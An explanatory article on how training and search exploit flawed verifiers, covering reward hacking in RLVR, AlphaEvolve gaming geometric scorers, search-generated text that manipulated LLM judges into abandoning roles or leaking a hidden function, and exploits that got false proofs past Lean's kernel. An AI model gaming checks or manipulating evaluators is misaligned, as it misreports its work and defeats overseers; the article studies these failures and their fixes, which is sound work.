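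When the final answer is correct, a flawed derivation does not matter to someone who needs only the number, but it matters to a student who wants to learn the method and to a developer who collects solutions with correct answers to train another model. For the student and the developer, the check has a specification gap because it tests the answer and not the derivation.

The same gap affects reinforcement learning, because an answer check gives every step in a response the same reward. In data from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), 18.2% of the steps in responses with a correct final answer were wrong. Training can also raise accuracy while making the written reasoning less informative. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports 17 tasks where an outside verifier could recover the answer from the reasoning less often after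 training than before.

Mang and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding the reasoning as well. They trained a second model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria written for that problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved with sound reasoning within 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and sudden jumps to the right answer fell by 71%. But the second model is a learned judge, so the developer gives up the program's fixed rules in order to check the reasoning.

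### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

In some puzzles, the answer is a general rule. A program can't simply compare it with a stored rule, because people can write the same rule in many ways. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies a common workaround. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it labels them all correctly.

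A model can pass without finding any rule by listing the eastbound trains: train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. In a disguised version, it writes that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, car 3_1, or another car from a list of names. The paper suggests that training may have encouraged the model to hide the shortcut. A simpler possible explanation is that the task asks for a rule, and the disguised version looks more like one than the plain list does.

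The researchers detected both versions by changing the names, for example from train 0 to t1, while keeping the colours and other features of the cars. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels after this change, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. They ran each answer on the original puzzle and on the renamed one, and counted it as a shortcut if it passed only the original. The model answered only once and never saw the new names.

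The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at four difficulty levels. The table gives the results for the 250 hardest. Its last column is the sum of the previous two, which is what the original check would have reported.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the original check | Total passing the original check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
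| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, would have ranked well ahead of GPT-5 under the original check, but it solved almost none of the renamed puzzles.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found more real solutions, which rose from 8% to 44%. A longer chain of reasoning works somewhat like a search, since the model can consider and reject more ideas before it answers. Other searches also raise the chances of both a correct answer and an exploit.

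None of the models without RLVR took the shortcut. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in full, so the researchers had to assume which of its models were trained without RLVR. They therefore also trained two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed puzzles. In the copy trained with the original check, the two scores separated at around step 250, and by step 500 the model's score on that check was about 3.5 points out of 10 too high. In the copy trained with renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

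The renamed check closes this loophole, but it doesn't guarantee a general rule. A model could describe each eastbound train by its features (one has a short red car and a long blue one, another has three green cars) and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass the check under any change of names, but it would still be a list of individual trains. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such answers.

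### When training finds a flaw

In the train puzzles, the model learned to exploit the flaw during training. But when Zhang trained models on incomplete unit tests, the share of false positives did not grow. Gupta and Joshi explain such differences by separating random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A model can't learn to cause random errors, so they mostly slow training. In one study they cite, flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. A systematic error is more dangerous if the model can learn to produce the property that triggers it.

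In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding deliberate flaws to an exact-answer check. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Trained with the correct check, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy. When the check also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, far below the model's 20.6% before training. When the accepted word was instead "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

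The words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. After "Certainly", it usually did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the output, because it could not run the code. In the example, the invented output was about −33.05, while the correct answer is 79.637.

The training method writes four responses to each problem, then makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two responses contain invented "python" output and two contain ordinary calculations, one correct and one with a mistake. The flawed check accepts all but the mistaken calculation, so only that response becomes less likely. Over many problems, ordinary calculation is sometimes penalized but "python" never is, so the model increasingly uses "python" instead. "Certainly" also becomes more common, but correct arithmetic can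 become more common with it. Once nearly every response contains the word, all four get the same reward and the model stops learning.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association by conditional advantage. They score each response by its true correctness, relative to the other responses to the same problem, and average the scores of those containing the trigger t:

C(t) = average of (r* − μ)/σ over responses containing t.

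Here r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r* over all sampled responses to the same problem. A negative C(t) means the trigger tends to accompany wrong answers.

How often the trigger appears before training also matters. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was in 12.8% of the model's early responses and "let me verify" was in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem, and accuracy was left at 2%. With "let me verify", accuracy still reached 89% because the model learned to do the sums before the phrase became common. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that rewarded that word had no effect on it.

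Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" flaw unreliable. When the check accepted only half of the wrong responses containing the word, the model did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but C(t) depends on true correctness, not on how often the flaw works. Average reward explains the result better. An invented answer is rarely right, so a response that combines one with "python" averages a reward of about 1 when the flaw always works, 0.8 when it works 80% of the time and 0.5 when it works half the time. Ordinary calculation averages about 0.2 at first and close to 0.9 after successful training.

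Ordinary calculation can therefore never earn more reward than a flaw that always works, but fairly early on it overtakes one that works half the time. When the flaw works 80% of the time, calculation overtakes it late, and in that experiment Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps. The comparison doesn't explain why the word failed to spread when the flaw worked half the time, since even that flaw earns more reward than calculation at the very start. Presumably the model's arithmetic improved before the word could spread.

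A more realistic flaw is a tolerance that accepts answers close to the right one. When the check allowed an error of up to 10%, Qwen3's accuracy levelled off at 69.2%. Accuracy was worse when the check accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, even though fewer wrong answers passed, perhaps because the model learned to aim too high or too low. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy levelled off even at a tolerance of one part in 10,000, the same tolerance used by the checker that Xin found accepting answers wrong by one.

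These results come mostly from small models doing arithmetic with planted flaws. The wider evidence also relies heavily on one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

They also don't carry over directly to search with a fixed model. In training, the model can learn to calculate normally instead of exploiting a flaw that works half the time. In resampling, the model doesn't learn, and the script returns the first response that the check accepts. If the model rarely solves a problem but often writes "python", most of the accepted answers will be wrong, even though the check rejects half of the "python" responses.

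## Evolving mathematical constructions against a scoring program

Many open problems in mathematics ask for an object that a program can measure, so a program can guide the search without a known answer to check against. For example, mathematicians don't know the maximum number of unit spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. But a program can check a proposed arrangement of 593 spheres by calculating the distances between them. If none overlap, the maximum is at least 593. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its search system AlphaEvolve had found such an arrangement, which has one more sphere than the previous record.

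Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of them of this kind. The paper and a blog post by one of its four authors, Terence Tao's *math discovery at scale* (2025), both describe how the search exploited the scoring programs and how the researchers repaired those programs.

### A billion candidates from a thousand model calls

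AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which a language model alters programs, guided by any advice from the user. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it numerically. The model then alters the high-scoring programs in the next round.

For most of the 67 problems, the researchers used "search mode", in which each program is itself a search procedure. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and it receives the score of the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

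This puts far more pressure on the scorer than sampling from a language model does. The largest best-of-n test described earlier used 60,000 candidates, whereas a thousand AlphaEvolve programs trying a million constructions each test a billion. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one candidate in ten million. If candidates were random, a single program would have about a 10% chance of finding an overrated one, and a thousand programs would almost certainly find several. Real programs follow rising scores instead of choosing at random, which can lead them to a flaw much sooner.

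Search mode removes one problem that affected the compiler task in SpecBench. A program that prints stored coordinates for 593 spheres is acceptable, because mathematicians want the arrangement and not the program. The remaining risk is that the scorer measures the arrangement incorrectly.

### Polygons with nearly coincident corners

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Because computers round distances, the researchers' first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the vertices in virtually the same place, where the differences between their distances were too small for the verifier to detect.

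For example, a verifier that treats distances as equal when they differ by less than a billionth would accept a false solution to Erdős's problem. If each corner of a triangle with sides of length 1 is replaced by four points, 0.00001 apart along a short arc centred on the previous corner, the result is a convex polygon with 12 vertices. From any vertex, the distances to the four points at the next corner differ by less than a billionth, but most of them are not equal.

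A stricter tolerance wouldn't fix this, because the search could move the points closer together. In this example, the differences in distance shrink with the square of the spacing, so placing the points ten times closer together makes the differences a hundred times smaller.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by scaling each polygon to a standard size and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In the example, moving the points closer now reduces the error and the divisor by the same factor, so the score doesn't improve.

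With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three other vertices at the same distance from it, a kind mathematicians had already constructed. It never found a polygon with four, an open problem for which it had produced a false solution under the old score.

### A sofa that could pass through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve produced a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The scorer started with a shape that filled the corridor, cut away every point that left the corridor along the path, and used the remaining area as the score.

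If the scorer tests only the listed positions, it can't detect what happens between them. For example, a plank 1 unit wide and 100 units long could lie in one arm of the corridor at the first step and, after turning, in the other arm at the second. It fits at both positions and has an area of 100, but a real plank would get stuck at the corner. With thousands of steps the errors would be smaller, but part of the shape could still pass through a wall between two steps, which programmers call clipping. A search for the largest area would favour paths that allow this.

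To prevent clipping, the researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. One way to prove this is to limit the movement between steps. If no point moves more than 0.001 units in a step, a point that is at least 0.001 units from every wall at each tested position can't cross a wall in between. The scorer can count only such points, though this also excludes a thin strip of legitimate sofa.

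For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues represented the sofa as a cloud of points and smoothed the path so that each step moved or turned the sofa only slightly. They calculated how many small cells of space stayed inside the corridor throughout. Standard geometry software was too slow, and its rounding errors built up over thousands of cuts.

### Scores that can't be too high

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits (usually about 16) and round off the rest. Suppose a scorer keeps only four decimal places and checks whether two discs overlap. Their centres are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they are √2, or about 1.414214, apart. If each disc has a radius of 0.70711, the radii add up to 1.41422, slightly more than the distance, so the discs overlap. But both numbers round to 1.4142, so the scorer treats the discs as just touching.

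Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by working with whole numbers and fractions. The program compares squares instead of calculating √2. The squared distance is exactly 2 and the squared sum of the radii is 2.0000182…, so the program correctly reports an overlap.

**Interval arithmetic** allows rounding but tracks it by storing a lower and an upper limit for each number. Here √2 lies in the interval [1.4142, 1.4143]. The discs can't overlap if their radii add up to 1.4142 or less, and they must overlap if the sum is more than 1.4143. Between those limits the program can't decide, so a cautious scorer rejects the arrangement. It would reject a sum of 1.41421, which is legitimate, unless it calculated √2 to more digits. Later calculations round lower limits down and upper limits up so that each interval still contains the true value. For example, three times √2 lies in [4.2426, 4.2429].

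Such small errors matter because mathematical records often differ by very little. AlphaEvolve improved the upper bound on one constant from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and improved another bound only in the eighth decimal place. A numerical tolerance that would be negligible in engineering could produce an apparent improvement of either size.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, a 2026 paper on a similar search, credits a separate zero-tolerance check with ensuring that its improvements were real. But strict checks can be slow. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which sometimes let errors through, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A developer can search with the fast verifier and test only the final result with the strict one. This protects the published result, but the search may waste time on exploits that the strict verifier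 rejects.

Exact arithmetic, interval arithmetic and the sofa's safety margin all support a conservative score, meaning one that is never better than the truth. Let V(x) be the true value of a construction x, such as a sofa's area, and S(x) its score. If a larger value is better, the scorer must guarantee that

S(x) ≤ V(x) for every x.

A conservative scorer's errors can only lower a candidate's score. If a construction scores above the old record, its true value must therefore also be above the record, however many candidates the search tried. Picking the top score normally favours a scorer's errors, but here it selects against them. This guarantee depends on the scorer having no bugs and measuring the right quantity.

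Sometimes a theorem provides the guarantee. One problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network for every possible density of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, which the scorer plotted as points on a chart and joined with straight lines. AlphaEvolve had to minimize the area under these lines. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below the curve, through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and reached an area below the proven minimum.

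The researchers replaced the straight lines with a proven limit on how fast the curve can rise, at most three units of triangle density per unit of link density. The new area could never be smaller than the true one, and the search converged on the correct curve.

### Results with the repaired scores

With its conservative score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible area for the original moving sofa, about 2.2195. Gerver's sofa has that area, and a recent proof showed that no larger sofa is possible. For a sofa that must turn both left and right, AlphaEvolve came within 1.5% of the best known design. Its three-dimensional sofa had a proven volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. The researchers estimate its true volume at 1.84, about 0.03 above the proven bound.

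AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The paper says only that the system improved "several". Some of the new records have since been beaten. On one problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones.

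Some constructions lacked a full guarantee when the paper appeared. In a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The coordinates of the 593 touching spheres were also approximate, but there is a proof that a small adjustment would make them exact. The polygons with nearly coincident corners also had tiny errors, which is why such a proof is necessary.

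### A language model inside the evaluator

The paper's closing experiments used evaluators that contained a language model. One experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. The player doesn't know which guard or prize is where, and may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door.

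AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the guards questions in English and then chose a door. The evaluator ran the program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored it by the average amount won. Choosing a door at random would win $70 on average.

Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards often misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then produced text that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, which raised the average to the full $110.

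The winning program asked a plain question of a guard who might be lying, so it would not work reliably in the actual puzzle. The evaluator still ranked it above the logically correct strategy.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a language model that had been told not to reveal it. The search found questions that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then limited the model to yes-or-no answers, which stopped the leak, but the model still gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

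The yes/no rule closed one loophole, but it couldn't make the score conservative. With the sofa, the researchers could calculate how far a point might move between two steps and subtract a margin. They had no comparable limit on how much text could change a model's answer. The guard puzzle needed a model only because its questions were in English. The researchers could have avoided the problem by requiring questions in logical notation, since an ordinary program could then work out what each guard would answer.

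### Who would notice an exploit?

Tao writes that designing a verifier that resists exploits takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort". In these experiments, much of that effort required mathematical knowledge. The researchers recognised the false result on triangles because another mathematician had already proved the minimum. On the first problem they attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the scorer's approximate area calculations. The researchers knew the scores were impossibly high because earlier work had proved that the constant was at most 0.411.

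A proven limit can expose impossible scores, just as a hardware limit can expose impossible GPU speeds, but neither reveals false results that fall within the limit. The best valid construction for that first problem scored 0.37, so a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a new record. For the three-dimensional sofa, the researchers compared their result with earlier designs, not with a proven maximum, so the score alone would not have revealed whether clipping had added 0.1 to the volume.

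Other exploits are easier to spot. Anyone who drew the polygons would see the points piled on top of one another. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, exactly the score with nothing discarded, which could make a user suspicious without any advanced mathematics. The evolved program had left out the step that limits how much to keep, and the evaluator didn't check for it.

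A correct score can also mislead. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums and products, and some of the sets it found slightly beat a long-standing bound on how these counts grow. The counts were correct, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the sets and would disappear for larger ones, which a less expert user might have missed.

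An unexpected score can also be correct. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of a limit the researchers believed it could reach. The scorer was correct, and the researchers had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. The search led them to two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

The researchers did get results outside their own specialities. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that they matched in a day or two what might take an expert in the field months. But all four are trained mathematicians, and the paper reports that AlphaEvolve did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. Their experience doesn't show how well someone without mathematical training would design a scorer.

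An automatic reviewer could help such a user. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes, and the system doesn't use suspected exploits as parents. But this reviewer is a learned judge, and the guard puzzle shows that a long search can exploit a learned judge.

The expertise needed to write a scorer depends largely on the problem. A program can check a circle packing by confirming that each circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap. A careful programmer could write that check with exact arithmetic, and *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) lists the problem's simple formulation among the reasons for its success. But the sofa must stay inside the corridor at infinitely many moments, and the triangle problem covers infinitely many densities. A program can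 test only some of these, so the scorer's author needs a proof that covers the rest.

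## Searching for proofs that a proof checker accepts

A search can look for proofs instead of constructions with high scores. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check covers the whole argument, so there are no untested inputs on which a wrong candidate could fail unnoticed.

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. Over 700 people have contributed to its mathematical library, mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

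### From source text to kernel

Lean treats a statement as a type, much as a programming language treats "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose someone wants to prove that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p". A proof of "p and q" is a pair whose first item proves p and whose second item proves q. The proof they need is a function that takes such a pair, h, and swaps its items:

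h ↦ (second item of h, first item of h).

Lean's kernel, which is unrelated to the GPU kernels described earlier, decides whether a proof is valid. It works out the function's type. The second item of h proves q and the first proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p", as required. If the function kept the items in their original order, the result would prove "p and q" instead, and the kernel would reject the proof.

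People and models usually write source text containing tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression", rather than writing these proof terms by hand. The elaborator, a much larger program than the kernel, runs the tactics and turns the text into a complete proof term. A tactic can use any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks the term afterwards. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as having "the minimum amount of machinery" for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

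### Why more search does no harm

The resampling ceiling is p/(p + q), where p is the chance that a draw is right and passes, and q is the chance that it is wrong and passes. For a given statement and a correct kernel, q is zero, so the ceiling is 100% whenever p is above zero, even if only one draw in a billion is a valid proof. If the statement is false, no proof exists, so p is also zero and the script returns nothing however long it runs, even with feedback or training.

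This assumes that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates a closely related logic into standard set theory with additional axioms. A contradiction in that logic would therefore imply one in the extended set theory.

A kernel bug can do far more damage than a gap in a test suite. The HumanEval tests that used only whole numbers let through one kind of mistake on one exercise. But if a kernel bug lets a candidate prove False, a statement that has no valid proof, the same trick proves every other statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. A search that found this trick could use it to "solve" any later problem.

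### Candidates that run code

A Lean source file can define new notation and tactics, and Lean runs that code while it processes the file. This feature, called metaprogramming, lets mathematicians write in the notation of their own field, but it also lets each candidate proof run code on the machine that checks it, like a Python solution that shares a process with its tests. The code could change what a familiar-looking statement means, or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A separate program, lean4checker, rereads the compiled file and catches theorems added this way, but Lean's reference manual warns that an attacker could craft an invalid compiled file to get past it.

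A model can also get past the software around the kernel without any hostile code. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a 2025 model trained to write Lean proofs. In its published solution to a problem about numbers whose product is 1, one step used the command `apply?`, which did not prove what the step required, but DeepSeek's checks still accepted the proof. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread started by GasStationManager (2025), Jason Rute said that DeepSeek had trusted Lean's front end too much. If the front end doesn't pass a theorem to the kernel, the kernel can't reject it, so the absence of errors doesn't mean that a proof exists.

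The inequality in the unfinished step was true, and Rute thought the model might have treated the step as legitimate reasoning. But a false statement would have earned the same reward. GasStationManager pointed out that this kind of training gives models an incentive to break the checker, and that nobody finds out when they do.

### Comparator

Lean's developers built a tool called comparator to judge proofs from people or models they don't trust. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem but not its proof, and the candidate supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes the main steps:

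1. It processes each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as text.
2. It checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

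Step 2 catches altered definitions. It should also catch a theorem that the front end has dropped, because the solution then has no theorem to match the one in the challenge.

The text export protects against a different problem, malformed data in compiled files. To save time, Lean normally loads these files straight into memory without checking their structure. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a false proof that used a malformed number in memory. The proof passed lean4checker and another checker, SafeVerify, but it failed in comparator because writing the number out as text turned it into an ordinary number.

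Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, replied that the everyday version of Lean assumes a well-meaning user and makes compromises for speed. It has severe flaws against a hostile user, and these may be impossible to fix. Comparator therefore treats both source and compiled files as malicious.

The axiom check also blocks false proofs that exploit compiled code. Lean's `native_decide` tactic lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a text function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) uses the resulting contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The false proof depends on an extra axiom, which Lean lists on request and comparator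 would reject under its usual settings.

A ban on `native_decide` would also reject some good proofs. GasStationManager found it in 11 published solutions from another model, Kimina-Prover. In the solution GasStationManager describes, `native_decide` only counted the members of a small set.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, the user hasn't already run the solution file, and Lean's kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels must be correct.

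### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used tips from experts to search for kernel bugs. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, but none in Lean's official kernel.

By July people had found bugs in Lean. On 22 July the developers released version 4.32.1 to fix one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A program running there already had more direct ways to cheat, and the bug didn't affect comparator.

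Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

Kumar's AI-assisted proof passed Lean's kernel, comparator and a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar knew that the proof exploited a bug, and used the proof as a demonstration to help launch a company built around Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. Both Claude and reviewers who read the file could tell that the proof was a cheat.

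The flaw was in Lean's handling of inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members; a natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested if the type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type, in this case for lists of trees. Some types have a phantom parameter, an extra label that none of their data uses. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression used as a phantom parameter could lead the kernel to accept a proof of False.

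Ordinary source text can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same expressions and rejects the invalid one. A metaprogram can bypass the elaborator by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator's text export didn't help, because the kernel still accepted the invalid definition after export.

Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract one part of a structure. Lean's kernel never examined the proof's invalid expression, and nanoda wrongly accepted it until the bug was fixed. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before the Lean bug was discovered. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

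On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The release notes from Lean (2026) advised anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found and fixed several other mistakes in the kernel, all of which required metaprogramming and were caught by nanoda. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, some of the soundness bugs fixed in that release could get past comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel.

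Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that candidates couldn't send such definitions to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. In a search over a model's proofs, banning suspicious code would probably still prevent some exploits, but it couldn't replace a correct kernel, because a candidate might get around the ban too.

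| Exploit | What it got past | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proof | Lean's front end | Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy |
| Hanson's malformed number | lean4checker and SafeVerify | Exporting the proof as text |
| Bug fixed in version 4.32.1 | Lean's kernel, from code in the same process | Keeping the candidate's code out of that process |
| False Collatz disproof | Lean's kernel, comparator and an old nanoda | An up-to-date version of either kernel |
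| Mismatched text function | Lean with `native_decide` | Rejecting extra axioms |

Srivastava and Aggarwal's claim that a model cannot trick a formal proof checker is therefore false of Lean as it stood in July 2026. The fault was in Lean's implementation, and de Moura stresses that it was not in the underlying theory, so the developers could fix the program without changing the logic. That would not have helped someone who ran a search that week and trusted whatever the kernel accepted.

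### How much does a second kernel add?

A simple model shows why developers want several kernels. Suppose a wrong proof has a chance ε of getting past any one kernel. If the kernels' errors are independent, its chance of getting past all k is εᵏ. With ε = 0.01, two kernels would let through one wrong proof in 10,000, and six would let through one in a trillion.

Kernels with a common design can also have a common bug. If there is a chance c that a wrong proof exploits a flaw shared by every kernel, the formula becomes

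P(all k kernels accept) = c + (1 − c)εᵏ.

The risk can't fall below c, however many kernels the user adds. With c = 0.001, the second kernel lowers the risk about tenfold, but the next four together lower it by only another 9%.

Even if the kernels share no flaws, ε covers only proofs that are wrong by accident. Kumar's proof combined a separate bug in each kernel. The user is sure to be safe from a search that can do this only if at least one kernel has no bug that the search can find. If each kernel independently has such a bug with probability b, the chance that all k of them do is bᵏ. Some bugs won't work together in a single proof, so bᵏ is an upper limit on the chance that the search gets a false proof past every kernel. But b may be much larger than ε. Both main kernels had such a bug in July 2026, so the last column of the table sets b to one half.

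| Kernels (k) | Accidental errors, independent | Accidental errors, with a possible shared flaw | Every kernel has a bug the search can find |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 | 1 in 8 |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 |

Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra kernels are worthwhile. Separate kernels can recheck a Lean proof only because Lean keeps the whole proof term, which takes a lot of memory. He compares the arrangement to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

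Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that nanoda caught every one of the further bugs that OpenAI helped to find. People found those bugs by looking for them, so there is still no recorded case of a second kernel stopping a false proof that someone believed. But the postmortem does show that nanoda did not share several of the official kernel's mistakes, which is the property the model requires.

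Other kernels are less independent. Lean4lean, written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, had the same phantom-parameter bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site run by Lean, also share errors. In late November 2026 the site ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted none. Nine other checkers made 29 errors in total, each a checker accepting an invalid proof. Six of those errors were on the same proof, which would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. Judging by their names, some of those six checkers are variants of one another.

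The Arena's invalid proofs include the Collatz exploit and other known tricks, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an undiscovered bug.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Proving a kernel correct would be better than adding another that might be wrong. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, a proof of False can't have a model, so con-leche can't accept one.

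This should remove programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of false proofs, but the guarantee relies on other software. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug there could have let a faulty proof through, though other kernels can recheck it, which makes this less likely. The compiler that turns con-leche into a program could also contain a bug. Breitner guarded against that by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proving that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so a false proof would have to get past both.

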